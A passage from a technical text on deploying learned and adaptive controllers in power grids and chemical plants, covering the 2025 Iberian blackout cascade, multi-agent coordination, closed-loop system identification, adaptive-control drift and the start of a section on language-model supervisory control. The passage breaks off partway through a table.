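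Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have enough time to connect the rest by hand.

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power whatever the voltage did. At a power factor of 0.98,

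$$Q=P\tan(\arccos 0.98)=0.203\,P$$

so 500 MW less output meant about 100 MVAr less absorption, as Albustami and Taha (2026) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout*. A plant controlling its voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. These plants absorbed less.

At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. The generators behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr, so this trip removed more voltage support than the 500 MW reduction. The 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, still inside the usual European limit of 420 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that a relay acts on the voltage at its own location, which is often behind a transformer and not visible from the control room.

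A trip spreads when the voltage rise it causes exceeds the margin at another relay. For example, suppose each lost MVAr raises the voltage at a neighbouring relay by 0.02 kV. A trip that loses 165 MVAr then raises it by 3.3 kV. If the relay has a 5 kV margin, its plant would stay connected after one such trip but disconnect after two.

About 19 seconds after the disconnection at Granada, 727 MW of generation disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by another 928 MW across several provinces. Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic schemes disconnected customers to counter the falling frequency. The schemes worked as designed, but disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage and can raise it further.

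Some plants incorrectly disconnected at voltages below the required thresholds, and several conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. Other actions that contributed to the cascade followed the rules. Spanish regulations at the time prescribed the fixed power factor for renewables, and operators damped the oscillations under a protocol agreed between France and Spain. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators) would not have. The panel recommends that generators control voltage wherever possible and that grid operators switch reactors automatically.

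### Side effects outside the reward

A policy rewarded only for damping would have scored very well in Spain at 12:22, ten minutes before the voltage started its final rise. Human operators took the damping measures in that case, and they could at least see the voltage. A learned controller ignores any quantity that is not in its reward or constraints, unless that quantity affects something that is.

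*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) tested this kind of omission on a simulated grid. One group of agents learned only to keep power lines from overheating and to respect a limit on the generator that balances the system. Another group also received a reward for damping, and it finished with markedly higher damping over the same 500 unseen load patterns. Only the agents with this extra reward learned to adjust voltage setpoints, the method grid operators prefer for improving damping. The other agents moved production between generators.

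The experiment shows that agents neglected a quantity that wasn't rewarded, which is a milder failure than making it worse. It also suggests that one correction can make another necessary. Once damping is rewarded, agents can earn more reward by moving voltages, so the margin to overvoltage trips needs its own constraint.

Some efficiency gains use up another control layer's reserve. Suppose a policy sets the pressure in a cooling-water main, and PID controllers beneath it position the valves that control the flow to each unit. The flow through a valve is proportional to its opening and to the square root of the pressure. If the policy halves the pressure, the pumping power for the same flow also halves, but a valve that was 60 percent open has to move to 85 percent to maintain that flow. Every temperature stays on target, but the valve can now open only 15 percentage points further, down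 from 40, if its unit needs more cooling.

Opening that valve fully would have given 67 percent more cooling before the change, but now it gives only 18 percent more. If a reactor upset needs 30 percent more, the valve opens fully and the reactor still overheats, although no problem had appeared in the energy bill or the temperature records. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the valve to stay below 77 percent open in normal operation, which leaves room for 30 percent more flow. The policy can then cut the pressure by about 39 percent instead of 50, which loses about a fifth of the saving.

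### Several policies on one network

A company that is happy with one learned controller may install more, each trained separately. Most experiments on this setup use electrical networks, because the voltage at each point depends on the power at all the others, as *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

Separately trained policies can all correct the same error at once. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) trained agents to charge and discharge batteries, each using only its local voltage. When several ran together in simulation, they charged or discharged too much at the same time and pushed voltages outside the permitted limits.

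A simple model shows why. Let each of $n$ agents make a move that would remove the whole error $e$ if it were alone. Together they remove it $n$ times over, so after one step the error is $(1-n)e$. Two agents flip the error back and forth forever, and three double it at every step. If every agent divides its move by a preset factor $\beta$, the error becomes

$$e_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{n}{\beta}\right)e_t$$

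With ten agents and $\beta=10$, one step removes the error. If five agents go offline, the error halves at each step, which is slower but safe. If the company adds ten more agents without changing $\beta$, the error flips sign at every step and never shrinks. The battery study also used a preset scaling factor and found that it had to be larger when there were more agents. The method requires no communication during operation, but someone has to remember to change the factor when the number of agents changes.

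Training the agents together avoids some of these surprises but makes it harder for each one to learn. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes a network with twelve agents that run batteries, solar panels and flexible loads. All twelve receive the same reward, based on energy lost in the network, and any of them can cause a voltage violation. Each sees only a small neighbourhood and a three-number summary of the rest, so an agent can lose reward for a violation another agent caused. The benchmark's documentation lists this problem, known as credit assignment, as open.

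Engineers choose which measurements an agent receives. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), each of ten generator agents receives measurements from the generators most strongly coupled to its own, which are identified from the network's electrical equations. Engineers could choose a policy's inputs in a chemical plant similarly, starting with the units that share steam, cooling water or feed with the unit it controls.

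Policies that keep learning also change the plant for one another. In the earlier example of the column whose top should be 2 °C cooler, a reflux policy and a steam policy might retrain in turn, each treating the other's present setting as fixed. The reflux policy first adds 2 points, the steam policy responds by adding 1.5, and the reflux policy then raises its total to 3.2. Each round leaves 60 percent of the distance to the final settings of 5 and 3.75, so the two policies converge. With the opposite pairing, each round would increase the distance by two thirds, and the policies would never settle. Each retrained policy could still pass a test with the other frozen.

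Yokogawa has since moved from one learned controller at Yokkaichi to several at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, using the same FKDPP algorithm. The companies introduced them in three phases. *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* (Hydrocarbon Engineering) says the agents were trained on a simulator and then connected to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in use. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

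In Turbomachinery Magazine, Cook (2025) reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and about 5 percent in electricity. Amine is the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and steam regenerates it. Operators often circulate more amine than they need, so the agents may have removed only waste. But surplus amine is also a reserve for times when the incoming gas suddenly contains more acid gas. The savings figures don't show whether the agents removed waste or a reserve the plant needed. Engineers could check by comparing records of gas purity during feed upsets before and after the change.

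### Dividing a shared margin

Suppose a reactor, a column and a product cooler share 100 units of cooling water, and their policies request 50, 40 and 30. The requests exceed the supply by 20 units, so someone has to decide which equipment gets less than requested.

A central coordinator can weigh all three requests. If its model shows that the product cooler can wait an hour, it gives the cooler 10 units and the others everything they requested. This makes the best use of the water, but the coordinator needs an accurate model of every unit and a working link to each. It can also be hard to train together with the controllers below it. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put one agent on each power line under a top-level agent, and made joint training easier by first training both layers to imitate an expert algorithm. It also adjusted the reward,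 since a single reward for the whole grid can destabilise learning. A coordinator would not have helped at Longford unless its model had included the exchanger's temperature.

A shared constraint can replace the coordinator with a price. Each policy pays $p$ per unit of water, and the price rises while total demand $d$ is above 100:

$$p\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ p+\eta\,(d-100)\bigr)$$

Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose raising the price by 1 reduces the reactor's request by 1 unit and the other two requests by 2 units each. At a price of 4, the requests are 46, 32 and 22, which add up to 100. With $\eta=0.1$, the excess halves at every update, from 20 to 10 to 5. With $\eta=0.5$, the price overshoots, and total demand keeps jumping between 120 and 70.

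*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) used such multipliers for groups of electric-car chargers that had data from only part of their network. Of the methods compared in simulation, its method had the smallest voltage violations and the lowest daily energy cost, about 125 Australian dollars against 130 to 150 for the others. It also processed past measurements better, so the multipliers do not explain all of the improvement. Prices suit slow, repeated conflicts better than upsets, because demand exceeds supply until the price adjusts, and Spain's operators had less than a minute.

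Fixed priorities work immediately and need no model. The reactor gets its 50 units of water, the column its 40 and the cooler the remaining 10. Anyone can read and test the rule. It wastes water when the reactor requests more than it needs, and nothing in the rule leads the top-ranked policy to request less. The right order can also change with the state of the plant. At Longford, the trips in effect gave the pumps priority over the exchanger's heat supply, which was disastrous after an hour, although the same order is sensible for a short interruption.

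| Method | Speed in an upset | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordination | As fast as its model and links | A model of every unit | An important quantity is missing from the model |
| Shared constraint with a price | Several updates | A measurement of total use | Demand exceeds the limit while the price adjusts |
| Fixed priorities | Immediate | An agreed order | The order is wrong for the present state |

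A plant could combine these methods, using prices or a coordinator for everyday economic decisions and fixed priorities in the DCS for upsets. It could also let the policies share only 90 of the 100 units and reserve the last 10 for the priority rule.

The size of that reserve depends on how fast it must act. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) calculates how much fast reactive power a grid needs to prevent overvoltage cascades, by location and response time, and how much more it needs if the relays measure voltage inaccurately. Equipment that responds after the relays have tripped does not count toward the reserve.

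Coordinators can also check proposed actions against the protection on other equipment. Albustami and Taha built such a check for grids. For each possible event, including an operator's own switching, it predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay until the relay would act. In simulations of four test grids and a 2,000-node system that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. The check requires the relay settings, and it reports plants whose data are too poor for a conclusion. Before applying a policy's setpoint, a chemical plant could similarly calculate how far the change would move each neighbouring unit towards its own trip.

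## Learning from a plant that is already under control

To check a command before it reaches the plant, engineers have to predict what it will do. They often base the prediction on plant records, nearly all of which are closed-loop data, recorded while controllers were already correcting the plant. Even years of these records may not be enough to work out how a valve affects the plant.

### Why closed-loop data can mislead

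Let $y$ be the deviation of a tray temperature from its target, and $u$ the deviation of the steam valve from its usual opening. Suppose that

$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,u_t$$

where $a$ is the share of the deviation that would remain after one step with the valve at its usual opening, and $b$ is the effect of the valve. If the existing controller always sets $u=-0.5y$, then

$$y_{t+1}=(a-0.5b)\,y_t$$

The records therefore determine only the combination $a-0.5b$. Three very different models all predict $0.7y$:

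| $a$ | $b$ | Effect of opening the valve | Command that should remove the error in one step | Next deviation if the first model is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Warms the tray | $-2.25y$ | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Warms it half as much | $-4y$ | $-0.7y$ |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | Cools the tray | $+3y$ | $2.1y$ |

Even with noise-free records, an engineer cannot tell whether opening the valve warms or cools the tray. More data or random disturbances would not help, because the valve position is always −0.5 times the temperature deviation. The models give the same predictions only while the old controller sets the valve. A policy designed from the third model would open the steam valve when the tray is hot, and the deviation would more than double at each step.

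Lasting disturbances can even make the records appear to support the wrong sign for the valve's effect. Suppose the feed temperature shifts the settled tray temperature by $d$, so that $y=gu+d$, where $g$ is the valve's long-run effect. The controller still sets $u=-0.5y$, so every settled record lies on the line $y=-2u$. The tray therefore appears colder when the steam valve is more open, whatever the true value of $g$. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that fitting a model directly to recorded inputs and outputs can give the wrong answer even with infinite data, because feedback carries the same noise into both.

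Real records are usually more informative than this example. If the controller acted one step late, with $u_t=-0.5y_{t-1}$, the next temperature would depend on $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ separately, and records that include disturbances would distinguish the three models. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves more generally that engineers can identify a linear process without a test signal if the controller is complex enough or delayed enough compared with the process. Changing the old controller's gain also distinguishes the models. At a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5, they predict $0.58y$, $0.64y$ and $0.76y$.

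*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows, in a heat exchanger example, that engineers cannot separate an unknown process gain from an unknown controller gain. They therefore need to know how the old controller was tuned when the DCS stored each record.

### Test signals and setpoint changes

An engineer can find the valve's effect by adding a small known signal $d_t$ to the controller's output. In the example, this gives

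$$y_{t+1}=0.7\,y_t+b\,d_t$$

One extra point of valve opening now changes the next temperature by +0.4, +0.2 or −0.2 °C, depending on which model is true. If $b$ is 0.4, the known controller gain gives $a=0.7+0.5\times0.4=0.9$. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses the same indirect approach for nonlinear systems. It first models the whole loop, then uses the known controller to work out the process.

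Noise makes the test longer. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 °C per step, and the test signal switches randomly between +1 and −1 point. Estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 100 steps. During those steps, the test raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 1.40 to 1.51 °C. A signal half as large would disturb the column less but take 400 steps.

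Setpoint changes can serve the same purpose. With this controller, raising the setpoint by 2 °C initially opens the valve by 1 point. Plant records already contain many setpoint changes, but operators usually made them for a reason. If they raised the setpoint whenever the feed was heavy, the records mix the effects of the feed and the setpoint. A single change also provides less information about fast responses than a signal that varies at several speeds. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough ways to determine all of a model's parameters.

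Tests have to stay within the plant's limits, and a column running 1 °C below its trip temperature has little room for one. Switching off the controller for a test may also be unsafe, and an unstable process cannot run without it. *Recursive Experiment Design* addresses part of this problem by choosing test signals that keep output disturbances within set limits for several steps ahead. Starting with small moves is still sensible while the model is poor.

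Reinforcement learning by trial and error also injects test signals, often large ones, and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partly trained agents on production plants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2021), however, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues trained a policy on a laboratory rig with two water tanks, without a simulator or earlier data. The policy was a PID controller, so they could start it with safe settings. They propose judging such methods partly by how much they disturb the process and whether the loop ever becomes unstable during training.

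### Offline learning and missing upsets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored records without trying any actions. This avoids the risks of exploration, but the critic must estimate the value of actions that are not in the records. *HOFLON* (2025), which proposes a method for start-ups and product changes, calls this problem, known as distributional shift, the key challenge of offline learning. In the tray example, the valve was always 1 point below its usual opening when the tray was 2 °C too hot. The records contain no evidence about opening it by 6 points instead. If the critic overestimates that action, training will favour it, and no later record will correct the mistake.

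Ali and colleagues' hotel controller had both problems. Its first version learned on simulators made from the building's records, which predicted what would happen next from what had followed seven similar past moments. On some units, the simulator reproduced the old controller's pattern of opening the cooling valve when rooms were hot, rather than the effect of the valve on the room. On most of the units, the valve had no effect in the simulator. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions, although they rose together in the records. Forcing the relationship to have the right sign fixed this and cut the error in six-hour energy forecasts to about a sixth.

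The second version learned directly from the records. Without extra safeguards, its policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points of valve travel away from the existing control. Ali and colleagues therefore added a penalty

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(x)-u_{\text{anchor}}}{0.10}\right)^2$$

where $u_{\text{anchor}}$ is the position chosen by an already approved policy, as a fraction of full travel. A departure of 30 points costs nine times as much as one of 10. The penalty keeps the policy closer to familiar actions, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on them. After a 60-day replay of past data, the team concluded that only an active trial could show whether the controller was better than the old one.

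Upsets are especially hard to learn from records. If a plant has two hours of upsets a year, they make up 0.02 percent of the data, and only about 1 in 18 random training batches of 256 records would include any. Developers can sample upsets more often, but this does not add new kinds of upset. The records also reflect what operators and interlocks did. If a trip has always shut off the steam at 95 °C, the records contain no data on what would have happened without it.

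### What simulators leave out

Developers can use a simulator to produce as many upsets as they want, but they often build it from the process equations, which do not include alarms, limits or mode logic. A policy trained on it may rely on situations that the real plant does not allow.

Alarms affect how a plant runs because operators respond to them. Suppose a tank has an alarm at a level of 85 percent, and operators cut the feed whenever it sounds. A policy trained on a simulator without the alarm might learn that 86 percent is the most profitable level. In the plant, it would repeatedly trigger the alarm and lose production each time. Developers can add the operators' usual response to the simulator, but the policy may then learn to rely on operators to cut the feed. The reward should therefore also penalize alarms.

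Leaving limits or mode logic out of a simulator causes similar errors. Without a rate limit on the cooling valve, a policy can cool a simulated reactor faster than the real valve allows, so it learns to wait longer than is safe before acting. Without mode logic, every command takes effect, so the policy never encounters a loop in manual or a restart after a trip, and nobody has tested what it does in those situations.

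Developers can add these features by running a copy of the actual DCS logic with the process model. They should also check that simple responses go in the right direction, which is how Ali and colleagues found their reversed valves. For example, opening a simulated steam valve should warm the tray. This check is needed even when the simulator matches past records well overall.

### The legacy control logic as part of the training environment

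Suppose a policy sends a command $v$, and the legacy control logic turns it into an executed action $g(v,x,m)$ that depends on the plant's state $x$ and the mode $m$. The next state is

$$x_{t+1}=f\bigl(x_t,\;g(v_t,x_t,m_t),\;w_t\bigr)$$

where $f$ describes the equipment and $w$ the disturbances. The policy learns to control $f$ and $g$ together. Engineers who change $g$ therefore give the policy a different problem, even if they do not touch the policy or the process.

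For example, let a policy choose the setpoint change $r$ in the tray example, with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$. The existing controller sets $u=-K(y-r)$, so

$$y_{t+1}=(0.9-0.4K)\,y_t+0.4K\,r_t$$

At the original gain $K=0.5$, a policy that sets $r=-3.5y$ removes the whole deviation in one step. An engineer later raises the gain to make the loop faster.

| Gain $K$ | Deviation remaining after one step, loop alone | With the unchanged policy |
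|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.8 |

Each retuning improves the loop when a technician tests it alone. But with the policy running, the deviation at a gain of 1.0 changes sign at every step and dies out slowly, and at 1.5 it grows by 80 percent per step. A faster inner loop causes the instability here, whereas a slower one caused it in the earlier lag example. A gentler policy with $r=-y$ would have stayed stable at all three gains.

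Replacing the valve with one twice as powerful has the same effect as doubling the gain, because only the product $bK$ appears in the equation. Changing an interlock can cause problems more suddenly. If a policy has learned to run at 93 °C with a steam cut-off at 95 °C, lowering the cut-off to 92 °C makes its normal operating point unavailable.

Batch plants have a similar dependence. Their PID controllers carry out a recipe, which is a sequence of steps and setpoints. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that such recipes are sensitive to PID tuning, and they train a policy to choose the recipe values and PID settings together. Later retuning only the controllers would leave the recipe values matched to the old PID settings.

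Engineers need to distinguish these changes from ordinary process drift and sensor faults, because the remedies differ.

| What changed | Example | How engineers can recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy control logic | New PID gains, a different interlock limit | Compare the current DCS configuration with the one used in training | Test the policy with the new logic before switching it back on |
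| Process | Fouled heat exchanger, different feed | The same executed action has a different effect, and independent measurements agree | Adjust or retrain the policy, or clean the equipment |
| Sensor | A thermometer reads 3 °C high | Measurements disagree with each other or with a heat balance | Repair the sensor and exclude its data from training |

Changes to the control logic are deliberate, so the plant can require a test of the policy before they take effect. Process drift needs continuous monitoring because nobody chooses when it starts. Retraining after a sensor fault can make the policy worse, because it learns to treat the false reading as normal and then misbehaves when a technician repairs the sensor.

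### Experiments that change the plant after training

Recent experiments have tested policies and learned models on changed systems, mostly in simulations of robots or vehicles. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) ran the experiment most similar to retuning a loop, reported in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. They trained a policy to fly a simulated drone towards a wall without crossing it. The policy chose the tilt angle, which the drone reached immediately during training. In the full simulation, an inner controller had to produce the tilt, and they varied that controller's gains without changing the policy.

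They tested each pair of gains from 100 starting points. The drone crossed the wall only when the inner loop was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less). No violations occurred at other settings, so this policy tolerated a fairly wide range of tuning. Rabiei and colleagues also proved that the probability of staying safe for a whole run is at least

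$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk allowed in training, $e_0$ the initial difference between the requested and actual tilt, and $D$ the total amount by which the policy changes its request. At each step, a share $\alpha$ of the tracking error remains, and each unit of change in the request adds $\beta$. $L$ measures how strongly tracking errors affect the drone's path. If retuning raises $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the subtracted term becomes five times as large. The bound guarantees nothing if it falls below zero, but it shows that designers can keep a policy safe through faster inner loops and smaller setpoint changes.

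Testing the inner loop alone can miss the problem on physical robots too. *Tune to Learn* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could produce working policies across a wide range of low-level gains when the policies were trained with those gains. But in a transfer from simulation to a real robot, a low-level controller that was stable under smooth commands oscillated once the policy was running.

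Changes to the process itself have had very different effects. *Learning When to Act* (2026) changed the mass of simulated systems after training and counted how often a safety override acted. For a pendulum, the override acted on about 30 percent of steps at 0.7 times the original mass and 5 percent at 1.3 times. The pendulum remained stable in all 100 episodes at the lower mass, but the policy depended heavily on the override. For a drone with a much larger safety margin, the override acted on at most 0.2 percent of steps.

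*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) measured how a process that separates methane from carbon dioxide lost and regained the required methane purity. An optimiser chose the operating point using a neural network model of the process. When the share of carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40 to 50 percent, methane purity fell below the required 90 percent within two cycles and approached 77 percent. After fine-tuning on new local data, the network predicted that a new operating point would give 92.17 percent. Purity reached 90.31 percent 16 cycles after the move to that point, exceeding the requirement by 0.31 percentage points instead of the predicted 2.17.

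Recovery can be incomplete without retraining. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) ran a small learned correction alongside a fixed policy on simulated robots. The correction partly restored performance after actuator faults and other changes. When the fault ended, the correction quickly faded and performance returned to normal, which is useful if a technician might repair the equipment at any time.

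A fixed policy can sometimes handle conditions it was not trained on. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tested one policy on simulations of four plasma discharges in a fusion device, only one of which had been used in training. In all four, the policy recovered from the initial offset in about 10 to 19 milliseconds and followed the target. The policy included an integral term, and the four cases came from the same machine, so the result provides little evidence about how a fixed policy would handle a change in control logic.

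### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy may perform worse as the plant changes, but engineers can compare its behaviour with the original test. A policy that keeps learning may recover, though every update needs a new test.

Learning can also go wrong long after a policy has started to work well. *React to Surprises* (2025) compared several neural controllers in simulation. The performance of ordinary networks repeatedly dropped sharply throughout training, even after convergence, because they often reached policies that destabilised the system. One type with internal memory also became unstable when it ran for longer than its training episodes. The proposed alternative restricts the network's structure so that every policy it can learn keeps the loop stable, provided the system stays within the assumed range of uncertainty.

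A controller that keeps learning may also lose skills it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025) studies this problem in building control. A policy that trains all summer on recent data could get worse at winter operation without anyone noticing until the first cold week. Keeping winter records in the training set and testing every update on them reduces this risk.

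Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. In *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control*, Alastanos, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya (2022) send a simulated reactor a weighted average of a PID command and a learned one. The learned controller gets more weight as its estimated performance improves. Raising this weight gradually removes the PID feedback, so the performance estimate has to be reliable. They also studied when slow changes in the process should trigger relearning. In shadow mode, Ali and colleagues' system learns each night, tests the new version on days kept out of training and can restore an earlier saved version.

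The timing of updates matters too. *Adapting to Change* (2025) tested learned models of simulated buildings whose walls and windows were renovated, and updated the models on a fixed schedule. It suggests updating them when performance declines instead. In a plant, a decline should first prompt a check for sensor faults and changes in the control logic, because retraining is the wrong response to a sensor fault, and retraining after a logic change needs a new test.

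### Parameter drift and bursting in adaptive control

Engineers met many of these problems decades ago in adaptive control, which adjusts a controller's settings while it runs. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a learned PID tuner sits above the control loop, just as the adjustment mechanism in adaptive control does. Classical methods compare the plant's response with that of a reference model, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward.

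Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how such a controller can destabilise itself. Its designers assume a simple first-order process, but the real one also has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. A typical rule adjusts a gain $k$ according to

$$\frac{dk}{dt}=\gamma\,e\,w$$

where $e$ is the desired output minus the measured one, $w$ is a signal in the controller, such as the measured output, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation.

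If a disturbance adds $A\sin\omega t$ to the measurement, this term appears in both $e$ and $w$ with opposite signs. Their product then contains $-A^2\sin^2\omega t$, which averages $-A^2/2$, so the gain drifts in one direction while the disturbance lasts. A disturbance a tenth as large still causes drift, but at a hundredth of the rate.

In one of their simulations, the setpoint was constant and the disturbance had an amplitude of 0.5. The output seemed to settle into a small steady swing, but the feedback gain, which started at −0.65, kept drifting until the loop became unstable. By the Routh test, the loop with their process becomes unstable when the gain passes about −17. The designer's simplified model is stable at any negative gain, as in the earlier lag example.

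Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The claim was controversial, so when they published the paper in a journal (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Later work showed that fairly simple changes to the algorithms could prevent the instability.

A quiet plant creates a related problem called bursting, which *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains for the same kind of process as the tray example. When signals vary too little to determine the parameters, disturbances can move the estimates away from the true values. The output then stays steady for a long time before it suddenly swings.

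With $a=0.9$, $b=0.4$ and the command $u=-Ky$, the tray temperature is stable for gains up to 4.75. While the temperature is almost constant, changing $K$ hardly moves the valve, so the gain can drift upwards unnoticed. At $K=5$, each swing is 10 percent larger than the last, so a swing of 0.01 °C grows to 1 °C in about 48 steps. The large swings give the controller enough information to correct its gain. The temperature then settles, and the drift can start again. A neural policy that keeps learning could fail similarly if its local slope changed during calm operation without affecting the reward.

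### The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which kept its gains as high as it could without making the aircraft oscillate. On 15 November 1967, this aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, then broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule and was not a learned controller in the modern sense.

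Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. About half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Its gains needed to fall as the aircraft descended into denser air, where the surfaces had more effect. In the traditional account, the limit cycle kept the gains from falling.

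The limit cycle began after the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) reconstructed the flight in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* and found that failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. They also blame oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and aircraft. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had earlier reproduced the system's abnormal behaviour in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96.

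The adaptive system had worked on earlier flights, but its adjustment rule could not handle the state it reached while recovering from a hypersonic spin. A learned tuner might similarly work well for years and then choose bad gains during recovery from a trip. Engineers can reduce this risk by freezing adaptation and restoring tested gains whenever the plant leaves the tuner's tested range, provided those gains suit the new state.

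### Which remedies work for neural policies

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise. If a disturbance never causes an error above 0.5, a dead zone of 0.6 prevents the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found, but it also leaves small real errors uncorrected. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) compared three kinds of dead zone for a quadcopter. Without one, the gains drifted and high-frequency oscillations appeared. Dead zones reduced both, and the aircraft followed its path about equally well. Developers can apply this idea to a neural policy by skipping updates when prediction errors are within normal noise, but the stability proofs for classical controllers do not apply there.

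Limiting the size of each update does not stop small errors from accumulating. Ali and colleagues' temperature forecaster learns every five minutes, with a cap that ensures one corrupt reading can move its parameters only slightly. But if a biased sensor pushed a parameter in the same direction by up to 0.001 at each update, the parameter could move by as much as 0.288 over a day's 288 updates.

Parameter limits, which control engineers usually enforce by projection, stop the drift at a fixed boundary. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that such limits keep all signals bounded for a class of systems that includes the one Rohrs and colleagues used. The limit is hard to choose, however. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reported that projection worked in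 experiments but that there was no well-defined procedure for setting the limit. In the example above, limiting the size of the gain to 10 would have been safe, but an engineer who knew nothing about the fast dynamics could not have known that.

Limits on how much each parameter can change suit a policy that sets a few PID gains. In a neural network, thousands of individually harmless weight changes can add up to a large change in behaviour, so it makes more sense to limit the policy's local slope or its distance from an approved version. The approved version should stay fixed. If it were replaced every night, a policy allowed to move 2 percentage points from the previous night's version could be 20 points from the original after ten nights.

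Persistent excitation is still necessary for neural policies, but harder to achieve. A varied test signal around one operating point may determine the two parameters of the tray model, but it gives no information about how a network behaves at another feed rate. Bloor and colleagues' survey describes agents by Byun and colleagues that optimise a batch process while deliberately gathering information about its parameters. On a continuous plant, engineers could schedule small tests at several feed rates and pause the policy's learning during long quiet periods. The tests would reduce production somewhat, and the pauses would make the policy slower to adapt to gradual changes such as fouling.

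## Language models used to tune or operate control loops

The policies described so far were trained on a plant's records or in a simulator of the plant. A language model is a neural network trained mainly on text, and it can propose PID gains, setpoints or control code for a plant it has never trained on. Engineers describe the plant in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and other software turns the model's reply into numbers. If that software also lets the model run simulations or issue commands, engineers call the combination an agent.

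### One control cycle

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) connected DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight language model, to a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes the model chose purity targets for the top and bottom products, and a predictive controller beneath it steered the column towards them.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
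|---|---|---|
| Read | Software collects purities, flows and recent errors | A reading is old or missing |
| Describe | It writes them into the prompt | A unit is wrong, or an important quantity is left out |
| Ask | The model returns two targets and a reason | The reply is late, fails to arrive or differs from the last one |
| Check | Fixed rules accept the targets or send them back, at most twice | Revisions add delay, and a plausible wrong target passes |
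| Write | A rate limit passes the targets to the predictive controller | The executed target differs from the chosen one |

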